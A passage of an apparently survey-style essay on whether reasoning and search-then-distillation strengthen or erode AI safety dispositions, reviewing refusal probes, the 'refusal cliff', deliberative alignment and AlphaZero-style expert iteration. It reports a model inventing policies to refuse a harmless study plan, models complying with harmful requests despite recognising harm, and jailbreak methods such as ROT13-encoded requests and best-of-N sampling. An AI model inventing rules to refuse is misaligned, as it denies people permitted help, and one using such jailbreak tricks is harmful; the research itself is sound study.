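In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) studied four open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, using 2,500 harmful prompts and several thousand harmless ones that resemble harmful requests. Four automated classifiers judged whether each final answer was a refusal. The researchers then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal state, to predict whether the model would refuse from its state at the first token of the chain of thought.

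The probe's AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, ranged from 0.84 to 0.95 across the four models. This is the chance that the probe gives a higher refusal score to a random prompt the model went on to refuse than to a random prompt it went on to answer. Guessing would score 0.5, and the maximum is 1. The probe's yes-or-no predictions were right 76 to 88 percent of the time, averaged over refusals and compliances.

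The first word helped little or not at all with prediction. The useful information was in the network's internal state, and could be read mainly near the end of the prompt, just before the model began reasoning.

That doesn't prove the model had already decided, because the probe reads the internal state after the model has processed the whole prompt and may pick up the topic or tone of the request. If thinking reliably led to refusal on some topics and compliance on others, a probe could predict the outcome from the topic even though the model decided while thinking.

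Changing a model's internal state gives better evidence of cause and effect. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, did this for a different decision, whether to call an outside tool. They too could predict the decision before the reasoning began. When they pushed the internal state towards the other choice, the model's behaviour flipped in 7 to 79 percent of examples, depending on the model and the test. The chain of thought then often justified the new choice instead of arguing against it.

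Reasoning models don't always commit this early. *Why2Speak* (2026) examined a model that has to decide whether to intervene or stay silent. When the model reasoned, its decision was hard to predict from its internal state until the end of the chain, where the AUROC reached 0.98. With reasoning off, the AUROC was already above 0.99 at the same point in the prompt. This model's decision therefore seems to form during the reasoning.

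### What happens when thinking is switched on

The more direct test is to remove the thinking. Ri and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each prompt with thinking and 32 without, and labelled each set by what most of its answers did. The two labels matched for 70 to 97 percent of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt.

Where the label changed, no model improved on both kinds of error. The table shows how often each model made each kind of error with thinking on, and which way thinking shifted its behaviour.

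| Model | Complied with harmful prompts | Refused harmless prompts | Shift when thinking is on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% | 6.0% | More compliance |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% | 21.2% | More compliance |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% | 38.5% | More compliance |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% | 44.9% | More refusal |

The compliance rates are high because Ri and colleagues chose difficult, adversarial prompts. On AdvBench, an older set of plainly harmful requests, Qwen3-8B complied 12 percent of the time and the other three models about 4 percent. A more lenient measure, which counts even small shifts in how often a model refuses, gave similar results, though Phi-4-Reasoning's differed slightly.

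They also cut each chain after 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent of its length and drew eight final answers from each cut. Even at 20 percent, the eight answers mostly agreed. The average disagreement was below 0.2 on a scale where 0 means the answers always agree and 1 means they split evenly. A split of 95 to 5 would give about 0.2.

Between 15 and 34 percent of chains of thought switched at least once between sentences that leaned towards refusal and sentences that leaned towards compliance. To measure the effect of a switch, Ri and colleagues sampled 100 final answers from just before it and 100 from just after. Between 71 and 92 percent of the switches had no statistically significant effect. About three quarters came when at least 95 percent of the answers already went the same way. The switches that had an effect nearly always moved the answer in the direction the text suggested, so real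 deliberation occurs, but rarely.

Forcing the models to keep thinking past their normal stopping point changed little, but inserting text at the start changed more. A short reminder to think about safety at the start of Olmo's chain cut its compliance with harmful prompts from 70.6 to 30.7 percent, but raised its refusals of harmless ones from 21.2 to 49.1 percent. Its chains also changed direction less than half as often, so the reminder made the model more cautious without making it weigh the request more carefully.

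### Other comparisons with reasoning on and off

Other researchers have found effects in both directions. *PowerBench* (2026) tested eight models on requests that would shift power. Compared with no reasoning, a low reasoning setting multiplied the odds of refusal by 0.31, and the next setting multiplied them by 0.21. A model that refused half of the requests without reasoning would then refuse about 24 percent and 17 percent. These are large effects, since only the reasoning setting changed, but the estimate of 0.31 is very uncertain, with a plausible range from 0.11 to 0.88.

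*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that reasoning changed refusal rates by at most 1.5 percentage points in four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3. In one Qwen model, it did change how the refusals read. The share with no explanation fell from 18.3 to 8.9 percent, and more refusals gave an ethical reason. The model still declined about as often as before, so the change in explanations doesn't necessarily show better moral judgment.

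The effect of reasoning may also depend on model size. *SafeRBench* (2025) compared Qwen3 models of different sizes with thinking on and off. Thinking made the smallest model riskier and mid-sized models safer, but it made the largest, with 235 billion parameters, riskier. The researchers suggest that reasoning improves safety once a model is capable enough to use it, but that a very capable model that leans towards helping also gives more usable harmful answers.

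In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), prompting models with "Let's think step by step" made only small and inconsistent differences to how often they refused harmless requests. The kind of responses used in their safety training mattered much more.

*When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) found that thinking raised the share of harmful answers to adversarial prompts by 3 to 11 percentage points in all three Qwen3 models it tested.

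Many of these comparisons use models with a thinking switch that doesn't fully turn thinking off. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) found that Qwen3-8B still wrote about 4,000 tokens per problem on a mathematics competition with thinking off, against 11,000 with it on. If the "off" answers contain some reasoning, the comparison will understate the effect of reasoning. Yuan and colleagues avoided this in their honesty tests by reading the probabilities immediately after the question. The problem is probably smaller for refusals than for mathematics, since a model can refuse in one sentence.

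### Where in the chain a refusal forms

If a model settles its answer before it thinks, sampling a new chain of thought for the same prompt shouldn't change the outcome. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi tested this in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025, revised 2026), using 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts and four open-weight models. They sampled five chains for each prompt and five answers from each chain, then scored how fully each answer complied.

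For many prompts, the answers varied between reasoning chains but hardly at all within one. If half the chains for a prompt always lead to refusal and the other half always lead to compliance, a reader needs to see the chain to predict the outcome, and can then predict it perfectly. GPT-OSS-20B's answers were almost this predictable. Once the chain was fixed, the average standard deviation of its scores was 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1.

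So the chain affects the outcome. This could be because the model reasons its way to a decision, or because it picks a direction at random in the first sentence and follows it. To tell these apart, Yamaguchi and colleagues took prompts whose outcome depended almost entirely on the chain, restarted the model after each sentence of the chain, and drew ten completions from each point.

In a Llama model trained to imitate the reasoning of the larger model DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence of reasoning often determined whether the model complied or refused. For a request about identity theft, nearly all of the 15 completions complied when that sentence described the question as something the model was trying to work out. All 15 refused when it said instead that someone was asking the model about it, although the two sentences meant almost the same thing. The same sentences had similar effects on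 a Qwen model that was also trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

The decision formed more gradually in GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI had trained to reason about safety rules, a method called deliberative alignment. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that a model which only imitates another's reasoning may learn the form of deliberation without its full function. But the two models also differ in size and in the rest of their training, so the comparison can't show which difference matters.

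A difference in prompts probably explains why this seems to contradict the early predictions by Ri and colleagues, who also tested GPT-OSS-20B. Yamaguchi and colleagues looked for gradual decisions only among prompts that the model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers, and GPT-OSS-20B had fewer of these than the other models. It can respond predictably to most requests and still decide gradually on a few.

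### The refusal cliff

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, found a different pattern in models that often comply with harmful requests. They trained a probe to estimate how likely a model was to refuse, and applied it at every token of the chain of thought. On harmful prompts, the estimate rose as the model reasoned, then levelled off about as high as in safer models of the same family. It then dropped sharply at the last few tokens, which close the chain and lead into the answer. The safer models showed little or no drop.

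Yin and colleagues conclude that these models recognise a harmful request and are set to refuse it, but that something suppresses the refusal at the end. They traced this suppression to a small share of the attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. When they disabled about 3 percent of the heads, the rate of harmful answers fell below 10 percent. Cutting the reasoning short also made the models refuse more often, which fits Ri and colleagues' finding that three of the four models they studied complied more when they reasoned.

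However, the probe's high scores in the middle of the chain may reflect the harmfulness of the request rather than a coming refusal. The probe was trained on refusals of harmful requests and ordinary answers to harmless ones, so it may have learned to detect harm as well as refusal. A model could represent a request as harmful throughout its reasoning without ever being about to refuse it. Training the probe on harmful requests that the model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers would help separate harm from refusal.

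On either reading, the model has to recognise harm and also act on that recognition when it starts to write the answer. Yin and colleagues found that the link between the two is fairly easy to repair. They trained two models on only the 700 examples with the largest drops, out of about 40,000. The rate of harmful answers on one test fell from about 32 percent to between 3 and 5 percent, nearly as low as with the full set.

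### Harmful aims that a model has to infer

In most of these experiments, the harmful request is in the prompt. A model that works through long documents may instead have to infer what someone wants. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) compared the two situations in 15 models. When the prompt stated the harmful aim, 95 to 100 percent of responses were safe on average. When the model had to infer the same aim, the averages fell to between 40 and 60 percent. A response counted as safe unless it fully served the harmful aim, so some of the safe responses were failed or partial attempts to help.

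The models that Fu and colleagues checked were good at inferring comparable harmless aims, so poor comprehension doesn't seem to explain the difference. They could usually work out what the material implied, but their trained refusals didn't reliably apply to conclusions they had reached themselves.

More reasoning helped a lot here. GPT-OSS-120B, a larger version of the OpenAI model above, responded safely in 12 percent of the longest cases at low reasoning effort, 40 percent at medium and 63 percent at high. In the shortest cases, the figure rose from 72 percent at low effort to 91 percent at medium and barely changed at high. Fu and colleagues also sorted GPT-OSS-20B's chains of thought by what went wrong.

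| Reasoning effort | Safe response | Didn't recognise the harm | Complied with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7% | 72.7% | 20.3% |
| Medium | 60% | 21.7% | 17.7% |
| High | 76% | 13.0% | 10.0% |

Most of the improvement came from more chains of thought identifying the harm at higher effort. The proportion of chains that noted a problem and went ahead anyway fell more slowly. The text of a chain doesn't always reveal what determined the answer, but these results suggest that extra reasoning helped mainly by making the model recognise what it was about to assist with.

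### Carrying out the first inclination

Unlike AlphaZero's search, a chain of thought has no separate value estimate that can outweigh the policy. The policy generates each sentence as a continuation of the ones before it, so if the opening leans towards helping, the rest probably will too. The chain will therefore tend to carry out the policy's first inclination instead of overruling it. From Turner's argument, we would expect this when a policy controls its own planning.

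Reasoning can still change the answer by bringing out something the model's first inclination didn't take into account. When a model has to infer a harmful aim, it has little reason to refuse until it has worked out what the aim is. More reasoning then helps it act on a tendency to refuse that it already had. When the whole request is in the prompt, the model has read it before it starts to reason, so further reasoning adds less.

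The tendency to settle on a stable answer might explain why reasoning helps honesty but not refusal. In the dilemmas that Yuan and colleagues used, the models were usually honest, and reasoning made them honest more often. On the prompts that Ri and colleagues used, thinking made Qwen3-8B and Olmo, which usually complied, comply more often, and it made GPT-OSS-20B, which usually refused the harmful prompts, refuse more of them. Phi-4-Reasoning was near the middle on harmful prompts, so it isn't evidence either way. The pattern is partly circular because these rates come from runs with thinking on, and four models are very few.

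An experiment could distinguish this explanation from the view that reasoning finds good arguments. Researchers would choose dilemmas in which a model's immediate answer is usually deceptive, then vary how long it reasons. With longer reasoning, the model should become more deceptive in these cases if reasoning only moves it towards its usual answer, but should still become more honest if reasoning turns up arguments for honesty.

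The pressure on the models also differed. In the honesty dilemmas, nobody asked the model to deceive anyone, and it had nothing to gain from either answer. A user who makes a harmful request wants the model to comply, and developers train models to be helpful. An agent in *Trilemma* has a task that a false statement would help it finish. In these situations, a model can use its reasoning both to do the task and to justify doing it, so honest advice about someone else's raise is weak evidence of how a model will behave when honesty would hinder its own task.

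A disposition that holds up under longer reasoning may still fail under best-of-N sampling. Suppose a model's opening sentence settles whether it complies with a certain harmful request, and 2 percent of the openings it samples lead to compliance. With a single chain, the model would comply 2 percent of the time, however long the chain runs. With best-of-100 and an evaluator that favours compliance, it would comply 87 percent of the time.

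## What happens when search results are trained back into the policy

When search overrides a fixed policy, it changes one decision but not the policy. If developers alternate search with distillation, which trains the policy to imitate the search, the action that search substituted in one round can become the policy's default in the next.

### Expert iteration

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, called this loop expert iteration. The search is a slow expert and the network a fast apprentice. Each round has four steps:

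1. The current policy plays games against itself, which produces a set of positions.
2. In each position, a search guided by the policy looks for a better choice of move.
3. A network learns to predict the search's choices from the position alone.
4. The new network guides the next round of searches.

AlphaGo Zero is trained the same way, except that the search also picks the moves in the self-play games and the network also learns to predict the winner.

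Anthony and colleagues tested the method on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. Their first expert was a tree search that used no network and ran 10,000 simulations per move. A network trained on about 400,000 of its decisions won 87 of 162 games against it without searching. A search guided by their strongest network beat the original search in 97 percent of games. Doubling the original search's simulations gave a win rate of only 56 percent.

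As a policy is trained on search results over many rounds, search improves on it less. In Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues' *Policy Gradient Search* (2019), a tree search with 800 simulations added 481 Elo points to a Hex network from early in training, 244 to one from halfway through the same run and 171 to the final one. Silver and colleagues rated AlphaGo Zero's network without search within 90 Elo points of the earlier AlphaGo program that beat Fan Hui using search.

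### How a rare action becomes a habit

In the two-action example, the habitual action is worth 0.50 and the disfavoured one starts with a prior of 0.01. Each search runs only 100 simulations. After each round, the policy learns to reproduce the visit shares that the formula gives, which become the priors for the next round. The table shows the disfavoured action's prior when that action is worth 0.60 and when it is worth 0.40.

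| Rounds of training | Prior if worth 0.60 | Prior if worth 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 4.5% | 0.55% |
| 2 | 15% | 0.30% |
| 3 | 33% | 0.17% |
| 5 | 70% | 0.05% |
| 7 | 90% | 0.015% |
| 10 | 98% | 0.003% |

Seven rounds use 700 simulations in this position and raise the better action's probability to 90 percent, while a single search of 10,000 simulations raised it to 88 percent. The penalty in each search keeps the result close to the current policy, which has already moved, and there is no penalty for moving away from the original one. Each round multiplies the odds of the better action by at least 1.8. Even a tiny advantage is enough given more rounds. If the disfavoured action were better by only 0.01, it would become as likely as the favoured one after roughly 55 rounds.

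The disposition in the right-hand column, which the evaluator shares, grows stronger with every round. A style that affects only choices between equally good actions could also last indefinitely, apart from random drift.

The rise in the middle column depends on several assumptions, including that the search is given both values from the start. If an untried action's value started at zero, as in AlphaGo Zero, a search of 100 simulations would never try the disfavoured action, so its visit share would be zero and training would lower its prior. The random noise in AlphaGo Zero's root priors helps prevent this. If the noise raised the disfavoured action's prior to 13 percent, the search would try it after about 20 simulations.

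The example also assumes that the network copies the visit shares. If it copied only the most visited action, the first round would eliminate the disfavoured action, which got 4.5 percent of the visits. With 800 simulations per search, the same rule would leave the disfavoured action as the only one. Anthony and colleagues compared the two kinds of target in Hex. The two networks predicted the search's move almost equally well, but the one trained on visit shares was about 50 Elo points stronger.

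Finally, the example keeps the evaluator's scores fixed. In a real game, a policy that plays a new move more often also generates more results for that move, so the value network can learn that an override was a mistake. A fixed reward model isn't corrected this way. If it scored a bad action at 0.60 when the true value was 0.40, the policy would follow the middle column and eventually choose the bad action 98 percent of the time. That loop would fail Christiano's condition that every round must preserve alignment.

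### Opening habits in Go and chess

AlphaGo Zero gained and lost habits in this way. It learned without human games, yet it rediscovered several corner sequences that professionals play. Ten hours into a three-day training run, it preferred a weak corner move. At 47 hours, it most often played the 3-3 invasion, which is also common among professionals. Later it found and preferred a new variation. 361points' *Patterns From Recent, Strong LeelaZero Version* shows a similar rise and fall in Leela Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaGo Zero. A simple reply to the 3-3 invasion appeared about a third of the way through training, was most common at about two thirds, and then gave way to a better one.

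In chess, AlphaZero rediscovered all the most common human openings. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) compares AlphaZero's first moves during training with those in about five centuries of human games. People at first overwhelmingly preferred to advance the king's pawn two squares and gradually took up other moves, while AlphaZero started with no preference and narrowed its choices.

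These programs played human-looking moves because they scored well, and dropped some of them when the search found something better. The programs didn't start with a human-like disposition, so they can't show directly whether training removes one. The Diplomacy programs that Bakhtin and colleagues studied are a more direct test, since they started from a human policy and moved away from human play.

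### Chess without search

A policy trained on enough search results can play well without search. The MuZero agents that Hamrick and colleagues tested kept 90 percent of their score without search at test time. In chess, the strongest network of this kind is Chessformer, which the Leela project trained to predict the share of visits each move received in its searches. It plays at about the level of a human master when it chooses the move with the highest predicted share.

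*Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) argues that imitating a search prepares a network imperfectly for playing without one. The visit shares are only a rough guide to the best move for a player who can't look ahead. The training games came from a player that could search, so the network meets different positions when it plays alone. Miłosz and colleagues therefore had Chessformer play against itself without search and rewarded it for results. To keep it near its original policy, P, they added the penalty KL(P, y), which became very large if the network abandoned a move it had once considered promising.

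After 2,000 training steps, accuracy rose from 93.9 to 94.9 percent on puzzles and from 77 to 81 percent on forced mates in four moves. Playing strength rose by at most 17 Elo points, with a margin of error of about 8.

The network trained without the penalty lost nearly all its variety. It gave 99.9 percent of the probability to one sequence of four opening moves, two by each side. About 22,000 sequences made up 95 percent of the original network's play over the same four moves, compared with about 1,400 for the network trained with the penalty. The network trained without the penalty was still about as strong as the original, so testing strength alone would not have revealed the change.

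The training mostly recovered moves that the network had almost chosen before. Chessformer originally picked the wrong move in 6,840 of the puzzle positions. Training corrected about 41 percent of these errors where the network had given the right move a probability above 30 percent, but none of the 390 where that probability was below 5 percent. Without a search, training can reward only the moves that the policy tries. Expert iteration can also reinforce moves that the policy would almost never play, because exploration bonuses and noise lead the search to them. Chessformer's training run was short, and a longer one might have corrected more errors.

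Miłosz and colleagues also trained a copy of the network only on puzzle solutions. Its puzzle accuracy rose to 96.8 percent, but it lost about 258 Elo points in complete games because training on a narrow skill had damaged abilities that the training didn't measure.

### Safety after reasoning training

Language models may suffer similar damage when developers train them to reason. The usual method samples several chains of thought for each problem, in place of a tree search, and rewards those that end in correct answers. If the problems are all mathematics, this training neither rewards nor penalizes refusing harmful requests. If the model refuses them less often afterward, that must be a side effect, perhaps of learning to attempt whatever it is asked.

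*THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found a negative correlation between reasoning ability and safety. It also cites a finding that restoring safety can reduce reasoning ability, which its discoverers call a "safety tax". In the paper's own tests of seven reasoning models from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill families, between 35 and 68 percent of the answers to HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, were harmful. The models were tested only after reasoning training, so the results don't show how much of the harmful behavior that training caused.

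To repair them, Lee and colleagues added an instruction before each harmful prompt, telling the model that the prompt was harmful and that it should refuse. They kept the responses that a separate safety classifier accepted, then trained the model to produce them without the instruction. This resembles one round of expert iteration, with the instructed and filtered model as the expert.

The table compares this method with four others on Qwen3-4B. DirectRefusal trains the model to refuse without real reasoning. SafeChain trains it to copy the reasoning of a much larger model. STAR-1 trains it on 1,000 selected examples from a larger model, and SafeKey adds a training signal to those examples. All figures are percentages.

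| Method | Harmful answers, HarmBench | Harmful answers, StrongReject | Harmless requests refused | Average reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 38.2 | 8.3 | 0.8 | 74.5 |
| DirectRefusal | 33.1 | 3.2 | 32.0 | 74.3 |
| SafeChain | 43.7 | 41.2 | 2.0 | 73.9 |
| STAR-1 | 33.7 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 74.6 |
| SafeKey | 32.4 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 75.9 |
| ThinkSafe | 9.6 | 0.3 | 2.8 | 77.2 |

ThinkSafe made this model much safer without weakening its reasoning, so the safety tax isn't inevitable. It worked less well on the DeepSeek models. The largest still gave harmful answers to 27 percent of the HarmBench requests, down from 52 percent. STAR-1 made that model safer than ThinkSafe did, but weakened its reasoning somewhat. The same classifier selected ThinkSafe's training examples and judged which answers were harmful, so the results may be too favourable if the model learned to give harmful answers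 that the classifier misses.

Lee and colleagues suggest that the models could still recognise harm, but that their tendency to follow instructions suppressed this ability. That fits Yin and colleagues' finding that 700 examples were enough to restore most refusals. But the instruction told the model to refuse, and a model that follows instructions might do so even if it had no remaining disposition to refuse. Lee and colleagues warn that the method may fail on models that have never had safety training.

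The instruction was essential, because training without it made Qwen3-8B no safer in another test. That test kept a prompt only if all five sampled responses were safe. A prompt that the model handled safely half the time would pass only 3 percent of the time, so the examples came mainly from requests it already refused and gave the policy little to learn.

### New behaviour or old behaviour made common

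How much training can change a disposition depends partly on whether it can create new behaviour or only make existing behaviour more common. Researchers have debated this mainly for mathematics. One side points out that a model gets no reward for a solution it never samples, and that base models often match their trained versions when both get many attempts at each problem.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined the source of this gain in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. On 120 problems from the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, a Qwen3 base model with 4 billion parameters solved 10.0 percent on a single attempt, and a version trained by reinforcement learning solved 19.3 percent. They then had the base model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's most probable token wherever the two models' top choices differed. Replacing about 4 percent of tokens this way raised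 accuracy to 18.4 percent, recovering about nine tenths of the gain.

Changing only the base model's opening to "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, raised accuracy to 13.2 percent. Most of the remaining gain came from substituting the trained model's tokens later in the response. When the base model's own most probable token was used at the points of disagreement instead, accuracy reached only 14.7 percent, so the trained model's specific tokens mattered.

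These results mostly support the view that training amplifies abilities the base model already has, since the base model generated 96 percent of each successful hybrid answer. But the few substituted tokens changed what followed, and the answers became nearly twice as long. Zhang and colleagues also tried a sampling method that makes the base model's more likely answers even more likely. It gave no consistent gain on the AIME problems, so the training did more than increase the probability of answers that were already likely.

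*New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (2026) takes the other side, arguing that reinforcement learning improves simple skills the model can already practise, and that these combine into solutions the base model didn't have. If a solution needs ten steps and training raises the chance of getting each one right from 50 to 90 percent, the chance of a complete solution rises from 0.1 to 35 percent. Part of the dispute is over whether to call that amplification or a new ability.

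The practical result for a model's dispositions is the same under either description. A model that almost never completes a harmful plan could start to do so often if training improves each step, even if nobody rewards the plan itself. Testing the base model with a few hundred samples would probably show no sign of this risk.

### Lookahead inside the network

Training on search results might also teach a network to look ahead by itself. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for this in Leela's policy network, running it without search. They used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves but a weaker version doesn't. In each puzzle, they studied the player's first move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move.

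Leela's network keeps separate internal activations for each square of the board. Jenner and colleagues replaced the activations on one square with those from a slightly altered position and measured how much less the network favoured the correct first move. The square where the player's second move would land had an unusually large effect. Replacing its activations could typically cut the probability of the correct first move from 50 to 13 percent. They also found an attention head that carries information from that square back to the square of the first move. Setting just one of the network's about 1.5 million such numbers to zero, in that head, substantially lowered the odds of the correct move in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A simple probe could predict the player's second move from the activations with 92 percent accuracy.

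This is good evidence that the network sometimes represents future moves and uses them to choose the present one. It doesn't show that the network compares many lines as a tree search does, or that it looks ahead in ordinary positions, since lookahead seemed likely in the puzzles used. Cruz (2025) extended the work in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, finding information in the network about positions up to seven moves ahead and signs that it considers more than one line. How much it looks ahead varies greatly with the position.

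### When caution overrules lookahead

A network that looks ahead can still choose a move out of habit. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move that Leela's network would choose after each of its 15 layers. They collected 8,648 puzzle positions where a middle layer had the winning move but the final output had a different one. The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87 percent of them, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. This is very close to the Greek gift example, except that the lookahead and the bias toward safe moves are both inside the policy.

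Jenner and colleagues' tests gave similar results on these puzzles, so the lookahead was still working. Sandmann and colleagues then altered the activations in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. The altered network solved 72 percent of the puzzles it had been getting wrong. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that it had missed before the change and missed 129 that it had solved. The weight given to threats therefore seems to be a main cause of the errors, though the researchers ran these interventions on only one network and don't know exactly how it produces this weighting.

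The training method would have favoured the right move, since Leela's self-play search gave the winning move 93 percent of the visits on average when Sandmann and colleagues ran it on the puzzles. But positions like these probably never came up in training, so the network favoured cautious moves, which had worked well elsewhere. When search overrules the policy, distillation changes the policy's later choices only in situations the network learns to recognise as similar. The full engine does find the winning moves with enough search, but the final layer's bias toward caution makes it search longer.

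All this makes habit harder to distinguish from deliberation. A system may still plan after its external search is switched off, and keeping a search close to an anchor policy may preserve whatever planning the policy does internally. Good reasoning inside a network may also fail to determine its output. For example, a language model could recognise a request as harmful and still comply, as Yin and colleagues believe some do.

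### Must search be part of the program?

Before there was much evidence, alignment researchers argued about whether neural networks search internally. In one online discussion, a participant suspected that AlphaZero's policy network already did some search and would have to do more to match the full program. Another replied that heuristics alone could reach any level of performance on realistic tasks, and that a larger network might do even less search.

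A third participant offered a counterexample. Players take turns adding A or B to a string, and a cryptographic hash function scrambles the result after each turn. After ten turns, the first bit of the result decides the winner. The scrambling leaves no pattern for a heuristic to learn, so a player has to work through the possibilities. The defender of heuristics agreed, but didn't count the game as a realistic task and couldn't yet define which tasks were. Chess is more realistic, and the results from Leela's network support the first participant's view, but they don't show that a much larger network would still need lookahead.

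In a later dispute about language models, one participant thought it was easy to train a network to copy a finished AlphaZero, but impossible for a network with fixed weights to copy the way AlphaZero improves. He proposed training AlphaZero to a rating of 2,500 and showing a language model every stage of that progress, and he was confident that the model couldn't continue to 3,500 without further training.

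His opponent answered that a tree search is an algorithm, so a model can write it out as text without a separate search program. A Go board with an estimated value for every point takes a few hundred tokens, so a long context can hold about 200 boards. The model could list promising moves, imagine the replies, revise its estimates and then learn from the revised estimates.

The first participant didn't object to this, because the proposal still updated the model's weights, which was the step he cared about. He imagined a Pac-Man player trained to imitate people who were kind to the ghosts. If the program then kept learning from its score, it would soon stop being kind, because the score doesn't reward kindness. This argument doesn't depend on where the search takes place. The same thing happens in any expert iteration where the evaluator doesn't reward the policy's disposition.

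## Reasoning about rules in deployed models

Training on search results can weaken a disposition that the evaluator doesn't reward, so one remedy is to reward it. Developers can also write the disposition as rules and train the model to check them while it reasons. OpenAI did both with o1, a reasoning model that it released in full in December 2024. If this works, longer reasoning should strengthen the model's refusals, because it spends part of its chain of thought deciding whether a rule applies.

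### Teaching a model to recall a policy

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a training method with four steps:

1. Developers train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. They show this model a prompt together with the part of OpenAI's safety policy that covers it, and have it reason and answer. A reward model that can also see the policy filters out poor examples.
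3. They delete the policy text from the remaining examples and train the model to produce the same reasoning and answers without it.
4. They continue with reinforcement learning, using a reward model that has access to the policy.

The third step is a form of distillation in which the expert is the model given the policy and the apprentice is the model that must work without it. Deliberative alignment trains the model on the text of the rules, whereas earlier methods used written rules only to label or grade training examples, so the model had to infer the rules from those examples.

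OpenAI's example is a request written in ROT13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places after it in the alphabet. The user tells the model to complete the request without printing the decoded message. In its chain of thought, o1 decodes a question about untraceable payments meant to keep the police from finding the owner of a pornographic website. It recalls the rule against helping people break the law, notes that the encoding looks like a trick, and refuses. Reasoning reveals the harmful aim here, much as it did in the long documents that Fu and colleagues used.

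A rule the model recalls can count against an answer, as an evaluator's score can count against a move in a search. But the same network drafts the answer, recalls the rule and applies it, so nothing outside the network corrects its mistakes.

### The original results

A system card is a developer's description of a model and its safety tests. In the card for o1, OpenAI (2024) compared the model with GPT-4o, which answers without a chain of thought. The table converts some of the published scores into error rates.

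| Error | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers to a harder set of disallowed requests | 28.7% | 8.0% |
| Unsafe answers in toxic real conversations | 5.5% | 2.0% |
| Refusals of harmless prompts that look harmful | 7.6% | 6.0% |
| Unsafe answers to requests with images | 1% | 4% |
| Refusals of harmless requests with images | 52% | 4% |
| Giving away an answer as a tutor instructed not to | 67% | 5% |

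On text, o1 gave fewer unsafe answers and refused fewer harmless requests. In Ri and colleagues' experiment, switching thinking on did not reduce both kinds of error in any model. With images, o1 refused far fewer harmless requests but gave slightly more unsafe answers.

The comparison can't show how much of the improvement comes from reasoning, because the two models also differ in their training. A model trained on the same policies might refuse better even if it answered without reasoning first. *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec*, an early blog post in response, pointed out that a model that scores about 95 percent hasn't fully solved even the easy problem of refusing ordinary chat requests like those it trained on.

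Recalling rules from memory can also lead a model to invent them. OpenAI had GPT-4o read the chains of thought behind about 102,000 answers to synthetic prompts and look for deception. It flagged 180 answers, and in 91 of them the model had invented a policy and withheld information because of it. Those 91 were fewer than one in a thousand of all the answers. In one, a user wanted a study plan for a university application. In its chain of thought, the model brought up universities' warnings about cheating with AI and likened the plan to doping, then refused.

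### Unsafe answers that remain

Deliberative alignment starts from a model that already has dispositions, and some of these may survive the training. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) tested this in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, using six open-weight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Seven reasoning models, acting as teachers, answered harmful and harmless prompts with the relevant policy provided. The researchers then trained the six models to reproduce each teacher's reasoning and answers without the policy.

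The training helped protect the models. Pathmanathan and Huang attacked two of them with a program that keeps revising a harmful request over several turns. After the training, the program's success rate fell from 88 to 68 percent against a small Llama model and from 68 to 18 percent against a larger Qwen model.

But the trained models were inconsistent. When the researchers sampled eight answers to each harmful prompt, many prompts that had led to an unsafe answer on a single try got safe answers more than half the time. If a model answers a prompt unsafely 30 percent of the time, a system that samples eight answers and returns the one its evaluator scores highest would give an unsafe answer 94 percent of the time if the evaluator scores compliance higher, and almost never if it scores safe answers higher.

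The unsafe answers also looked more like the original model's. On these answers, the trained and original models' token probabilities had a lower average KL divergence, and the two models' internal states at the end of the answer were more alike. Pathmanathan and Huang conclude that the unsafe behaviour comes from the original model. Their system draws eight answers and returns the one on which the two models' internal states differ most. This is the reverse of an anchor penalty, because the search deliberately moves away from the original model's policy.

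The table shows relative changes from a single answer, so a 28 percent cut would lower a success rate of 40 percent to about 29 percent. The first three columns cover the success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, on three test sets. The last two cover scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge.

| Answer chosen from the eight | DAN | WildJailbreak | StrongREJECT | Mathematics | Knowledge |
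|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random one | +1.5% | −0.3% | +2.6% | −1.6% | −1.0% |
| The one the model is most certain of | +46.2% | +75.5% | +87.2% | +6.0% | −5.8% |
| The one least like the original model | −28.2% | −31.3% | −35.4% | −7.6% | −11.4% |
| Least like the original, after reinforcement learning | −21.9% | −35.3% | −48.0% | −5.3% | −9.7% |

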